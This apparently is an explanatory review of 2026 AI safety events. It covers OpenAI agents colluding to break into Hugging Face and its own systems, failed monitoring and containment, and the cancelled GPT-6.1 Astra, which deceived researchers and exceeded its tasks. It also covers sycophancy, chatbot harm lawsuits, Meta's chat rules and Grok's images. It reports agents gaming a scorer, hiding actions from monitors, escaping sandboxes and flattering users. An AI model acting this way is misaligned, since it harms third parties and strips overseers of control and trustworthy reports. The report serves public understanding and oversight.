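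The delay cost Anthropic two months of ordinary sales, and the company had also promised up to $100 million in free use to the organisations with access. But the announcement advertised the model to the large companies Anthropic wants as customers. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic lost money overall.

### What was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

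Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the test's automated scorer in the hope of fooling it.

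Many of the agents had a task they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, while others had the same doubts but carried on once another agent told them to.

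| Safeguard | State during the July tests |
|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Off on purpose, so that OpenAI could measure the models' full ability |
| Standard instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions | Absent, though OpenAI uses them in its products |
| Automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Active on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests |
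| No internet access | In force, but agents could reach the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages |
| Separation between agents | In force, but agents could leave each other notes on the same service |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since they hide what a model can do and anyone who stole the model could remove the filters. But without the filters and the monitoring, OpenAI depended almost entirely on the isolated environment while testing how well the models could break through such barriers.

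OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. But if seven agents had attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, one of them might still have found a way in and told the others.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it already understood, and had used that knowledge to improve detection. Someone would also have had to act on the alert.

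### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

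The agents continued until 4 July, when their activity brought down the package service. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights over it. Staff removed that access, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, though other staff had identified it more than a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying because better monitoring would not have fixed it. The monitoring worked on 27 June, but people decided to let the run continue.

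OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If the system had classed the 27 June alert as that severe, the staff on duty would have had to show that the scanning was harmless or pause. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Who told the public, and when

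Hugging Face discovered the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it had told law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

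On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its agents, which by then were attacking its own research systems. It took OpenAI nine days, until 20 July, to find out that the agents had also entered Hugging Face's servers, and it told the public the next day. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

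In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. This was accurate but easy to misread. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the rest ran on an internal research model. A model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had taken part in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Astra itself had not.

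OpenAI took much longer to disclose another case. On 18 June, one of its agents, assigned to research health spending, gained access to an Australian government statistics service and then to three more government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The public would probably never have heard about most of this activity without the review that came after July.

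Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers. But under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation didn't cover how well its safeguards worked, the quality of its response or how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked.

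The three people had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The evidence about missing safeguards and the decision of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented such embarrassing evidence, but outsiders might have found more. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs, which includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

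### Anthropic's break-ins

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases went back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

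Anthropic stopped external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, describes both steps. An accident, rather than Anthropic's scaling policy, prompted them, because the policy's remaining duties to delay depended on how the company's models and safeguards compared with its rivals'. Stopping the evaluations also had a drawback for safety, because outsiders use them to learn what a model can do.

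Better management at one company would not have prevented all of these incidents. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). UA.News reports that the institute had also set some tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete as intended. Such tasks seem to have encouraged agents at both the institute and OpenAI to look for a way round the rules.

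### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models on their capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Broadly, a model with a High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one with a Critical capability could create new ways. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

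| Level | What the model can do in cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it plans no release |

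The July break-in exposed a gap in these rules. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the company never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. If that model was also High, the framework did not require safeguards for it, because High models needed them only before release.

Perhaps High was too low a rating. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds much like its definition of Critical. OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents had pooled their work and that some had far more computing time than its customers get. Wijk and colleagues agree that a single agent probably could not have achieved everything the group did. But anyone with enough computing power can run hundreds of copies of a model, so a rating that considers only one copy understates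 the danger.

### The August pause

On 6 August OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written rule slowing a company down. OpenAI acted before confirming the rating, and its framework gave it a reason to apply safeguards to a model that no customer had used.

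OpenAI had already stopped more work because of the Hugging Face break-in than it did because of the rule. Immediately after the break-in, it paused use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing both the break-in and the evidence about Astra.

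Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI judged that its new requirements were in place.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. That percentage matches OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research, but it is a share of a much smaller total. The monitoring may be harder to cut quietly than the pledged research, because OpenAI's rules now require it whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

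Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to revise the framework itself. The revision could require safeguards for any model that can attack other systems, whether or not OpenAI intends to sell it, which would close the gap exposed in July. Until then, the monitoring requirement is a company practice that OpenAI could change more easily than a published framework.

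### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first alarm.

OpenAI may release a model with a Critical rating if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports, among other evidence, that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account checks would have to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse.

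OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets nearby. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, but Astra never did. Neither model had the cyber safeguards that the customer versions have.

That result is impressive, but it may reflect Astra's behaviour in tests more than in ordinary use. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifying how the test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider signs that it can recognise an evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described Astra as better at hiding. If Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, the safeguard that OpenAI expanded most after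 July becomes less useful just as the models become more dangerous.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can withdraw those abilities from a few accounts much more easily than it could withdraw them after a general release.

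The safeguards make the product worse for some customers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that they sometimes flag legitimate work as hacking or unauthorised behaviour, even when the task has nothing to do with security. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review an action, but if a business has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. OpenAI accepted these interruptions at launch and said it would try to reduce them, so outsiders should watch whether it also publishes how many harmful actions the adjusted monitors miss.

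### The September pause

OpenAI's new barriers failed within about three weeks of the August restart. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but this appears to be a typo for 20 September, the day the pause began.

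OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used and errors in how it had set up its services. They could exploit these to escape from isolated computers, move between systems, communicate across barriers and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred internet access during frontier training.

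An accident led to this pause too, but OpenAI responded more strongly than in June. Staff had let a suspicious run continue then, while this time OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models after a limited escape. But the findings also show that it had restarted its largest run in August behind defences that its own agents could get through. Similar testing before the restart might have found at least some of the weaknesses without another escape.

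The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. This finding does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. Such routes may be acceptable if staff react quickly to the monitors, but they failed to do so on 27 June.

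### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. According to UA.News, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the requirements for staying within a task, getting permission for actions and communicating with the user.

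These faults matter more in a model that works alone for long periods. A chatbot that exceeds its instructions produces a bad answer, but an agent with access to a company's systems can delete files or send messages before anyone notices. If the agent also misreports what it did, the user may never discover the damage.

The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a product for safety reasons, but it is less clear which rule required it. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. A dangerous level of ability would not have been enough, because GPT-6 Astra was already Critical and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. In August, OpenAI had said that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, but it did not publish a score that a model must reach. Outsiders therefore know that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but not how far short it fell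 or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. By late September the Hugging Face break-in had brought investigations and public criticism, and another incident with a newly released model would have been very damaging to OpenAI. The company's internal test results would be the best evidence of how much safety and outside pressure each counted. If GPT-6.1 Astra did much worse than GPT-6 Astra, safety alone could explain the decision, but if their results were similar, OpenAI had probably raised its standard.

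OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. It charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost some sales and whatever it had spent preparing that version, but it was still able to raise money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. The short gap could mean that OpenAI rushed or that it corrected the training quickly. An evaluator could find out which by giving both versions the same tests, preferably including some that OpenAI had never used in training.

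### What had resumed by December

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, and by December it was selling a stronger Astra than the one it had delayed in August. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack remained a research prototype that OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI had believed the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

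The public did not learn that training had restarted until 23 October, more than three weeks later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed a flaw it had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing its own defences. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now done so, which makes other people's systems safer too.

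The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

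## Harm to chatbot users: what companies promised and what they shipped

The pauses of 2026 were mainly about hacking, but chatbots can also harm people in ordinary conversation, and the companies' strictest tests were not designed to catch that. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all had written rules for how their products should behave. OpenAI's chatbot broke the company's rules, Meta's rules allowed some of the harm, and xAI's product made images that the company's rules banned when users asked for them.

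### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the release.

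OpenAI's safety framework required the tests but set no minimum time for them, so rushing them in a week did not break the rule. The tests also concerned dangers such as biological weapons, and a longer round might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would talk to a lonely teenager. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that lawyers for seven people who sued in November 2025 claim OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

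### The agreeable update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, discourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

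OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

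Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions and in an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not built a pre-release test for it. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. Willison (2025) considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI called it "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

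OpenAI then promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as keeping that promise, although that model's fault was not flattery. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI has since launched a model despite testers' doubts.

### Why the test could not detect the harm

Companies can measure user approval every day, while serious harm is rare, often delayed and hard to attribute. Suppose a company gives an update to 50,000 people for a week and compares them with 50,000 others. Each person rates one answer, and the share of thumbs-up is 61% with the update and 60% without it. That difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the company can be fairly confident that users prefer the update.

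Now suppose the update also doubles the rate of serious harm, from one user in a million each week to two. The company should expect 0.05 cases in the old group and 0.1 in the new one, so it will almost certainly see none in either. To detect the doubling reliably, it would need more than 20 million people in each group. But if it releases the update to 500 million weekly users, another 500 people will come to serious harm every week. ChatGPT had that many weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

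Even then, the company might not recognise those cases, because users who die and users who switch to a rival's chatbot both stop sending messages.

A company can test for this danger before anyone gets hurt by running a model through thousands of simulated conversations with someone in crisis and counting the bad answers. So the arithmetic that explains why an A/B test missed the danger doesn't excuse a company for relying on one.

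### The lawsuits over deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, discussed suicide methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. In an amended complaint, they added that just before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it replaced its instructions to refuse to discuss suicide with instructions to stay in the conversation.

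OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That may well be true, but it may not answer the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and then say something dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

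Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that people often connect with the Raine case. His family's case is about GPT-4o as it had been since its launch.

More suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which classed five of the eight suits it discussed as wrongful death cases, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 that way. The people who died in those five cases were between 16 and 48 years old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated suits at 33 by 1 December.

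The Raines rely partly on strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under strict liability, a family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but the doctrine traditionally applies to products, not services. In separate cases about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a tangible product, and that the First Amendment protects its conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). If the court accepted only the first argument, the plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence.

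The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have called the police. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs allege that two employees had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not reach its threshold for contacting them, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

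| Proceedings | Central allegation | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, including Raine | ChatGPT encouraged suicide, delusions or other harm | Pending |
| Federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut | ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | Pending, after OpenAI failed to stop it |
| 41 federal suits over Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI should have warned the police | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; hearing on a move to Canada due on 17 December |
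| Separate suits by Florida and eight other states | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Pending; Florida sued in June and the others in October |

The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the Connecticut suit can continue. The ruling doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the deaths. The evidence behind the suits varies. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, as Hindustan Times reports.

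The eight states have an easier task in one respect, because they can argue that OpenAI deceived consumers without having to prove what caused a particular death. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They count its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as part of that deception. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

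### How many users are at risk, and what has helped

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate counts people who may be in danger and does not show that ChatGPT harmed them. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a year, so any service this large would have many such people among its users.

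The estimate makes it hard to treat such conversations as an unusual use of the product. A month after publishing it, OpenAI used the word "unforeseeable" in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. But a court would have to consider what the company could have foreseen before Adam died, and OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that personal advice had not been a primary focus.

Along with the estimate, OpenAI published some results for an updated GPT-5. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test, the share of answers that failed OpenAI's standard fell from 23% with the previous GPT-5 to 9% with the updated model. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% can't be used as the failure rate for the 1.2 million people.

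The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found the opposite shortly before. It gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had bypassed the ChatGPT app, which has extra protections, and had tested GPT-5 before the October improvements. Both results could be right, in which case users had a less safe model for about two months before those improvements.

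OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, but restored the model for paying customers within days because they missed it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Bowen Wan, the woman in that lawsuit, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy medication. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec does not let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model had been discontinued.

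Another family is suing OpenAI over a death that happened after the company introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that on 30 March 2026 Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say nobody alerted them. OpenAI can alert parents only if they and their child have linked their accounts. Either the Habibs had done this and the safeguard failed, or it never covered Mathias, as may be true of most teenagers whose parents don't know how they use ChatGPT.

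OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits, in August 2026. A lower rate of bad answers is a good reason to expect fewer injuries. To confirm that injuries fell, someone would have to compare chat records with medical records, and OpenAI would have to give an outside researcher access to the chat records.

### Meta's rules on conversations with children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and compliment a child's looks, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

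Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It said they were errors and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibited sexualising children. But people who train and review chatbots work from documents like this one, so for them the examples were the policy. If the passages were a mistake, several departments missed it, and the public could not have caught it because it had seen only the stricter rules.

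Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help instead of discussing self-harm or eating disorders. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Outsiders could easily check the suspension, unlike the retraining, because anyone with a teenager's account could see whether the characters were gone.

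These changes did little for vulnerable adults. Reuters also reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man of 76, died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman and given him an address. The leaked rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real. According to two of Reuters' sources, Mark Zuckerberg had earlier complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Companies can tell within days whether users are bored by measuring how long they keep chatting.

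Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the rules, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. Neither step was a finding that Meta had broken the law. The states' settlement with Meta in August 2026 did not resolve that question either, because it came in a case that Bernard and Hendrix describe as being about teenagers and social media.

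### Grok's sexualised images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that they could post a stranger's photograph and ask xAI's Grok to show the person in a bikini or even less clothing. Grok posted the images as public replies. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented. Even if nine out of ten had, which is very hard to believe, about 300,000 images would show people who hadn't.

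X first threatened to punish users who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting because it turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers.

Reuters tested this by having nine reporters upload photographs of themselves and colleagues, fully clothed, and tell Grok that the person had not consented. Around the time of the announcement, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). Two weeks later it still did so for 29 of 43 (67%), although X had described a complete block. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or similar requests, so the necessary filters existed. The reporters chose the prompts themselves, and Grok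 may have refused other kinds more often.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris office in February. None of these steps determined whether xAI had broken the law.

The difficulty of detecting harm largely explains OpenAI's failure in April 2025, but not xAI's, because the harm to the people in the photographs was immediate, public and extensive. Most of those people weren't using Grok, so their distress would not have lowered its ratings. The users who asked for the images got what they wanted and would have counted as satisfied customers.

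### Present harms and talk of extinction

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update gives some support to critics such as Luccioni and Bender, who object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In May 2025 the company had extensive tests for frontier risks such as biological weapons, and its evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of a model's general behaviour were "less robust and formalized", and the warning about the sycophantic update came from a few testers who felt vaguely uneasy.

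But this doesn't establish that work on extinction risk took resources from protecting users. Meta's chief scientist at the time dismissed fears of an AI takeover, yet the company's rules for chatbot conversations with children were worse than anything OpenAI is known to have written. If talk of extinction were the main cause of neglect, Meta should have done better. Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation, and it applies to all three companies.

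People who worry about catastrophe reply that the same failures of testing cause both kinds of harm, and they have good evidence. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, an imperfect measure of whether it had helped, and the model learned to flatter. The Hugging Face agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which was also an imperfect measure. In both cases, OpenAI carried on after its staff had seen signs of trouble.

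The remedies overlap less than the causes. Age checks won't contain a hacking agent, for example, and an isolated test environment doesn't help a teenager in distress. A company with a fixed safety budget has to divide it, so the critics' concern about priorities remains reasonable. Present harms make it easier to judge a company because mistakes become visible soon enough to correct. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. If a company keeps missing such problems, there is less reason to trust its assurances about dangers nobody has seen yet.

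The states are pursuing both concerns. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want the courts to change how ChatGPT treats young users and to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in Iowa's case, the state could compare how the company tested its chatbot for teenagers with how it tested its agents.

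## What employees do when they think their company is wrong

Employees often see a fault in an AI system before customers, courts or regulators do. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the flattering update before its release, and the company's staff found the agents' message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee who thinks the work is unsafe can argue inside the company, refuse a task, report it to an authority, speak in public or leave.

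### Arguing inside and refusing a task

Objecting internally is usually the least risky option for an employee and the easiest for a company to ignore. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this exchange from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the break-in. The lawmakers now use the warning as evidence against the company, complaining that OpenAI left it out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

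Employees who refuse a task have more influence when they are hard to replace. During Google's Maven dispute in 2018, nine engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government contracts, and Bloomberg reported that Google postponed it. Public examples from frontier developers are scarce, perhaps because a manager can usually give the task to someone else without outsiders hearing about it.

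### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign when he left OpenAI that spring. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

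Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

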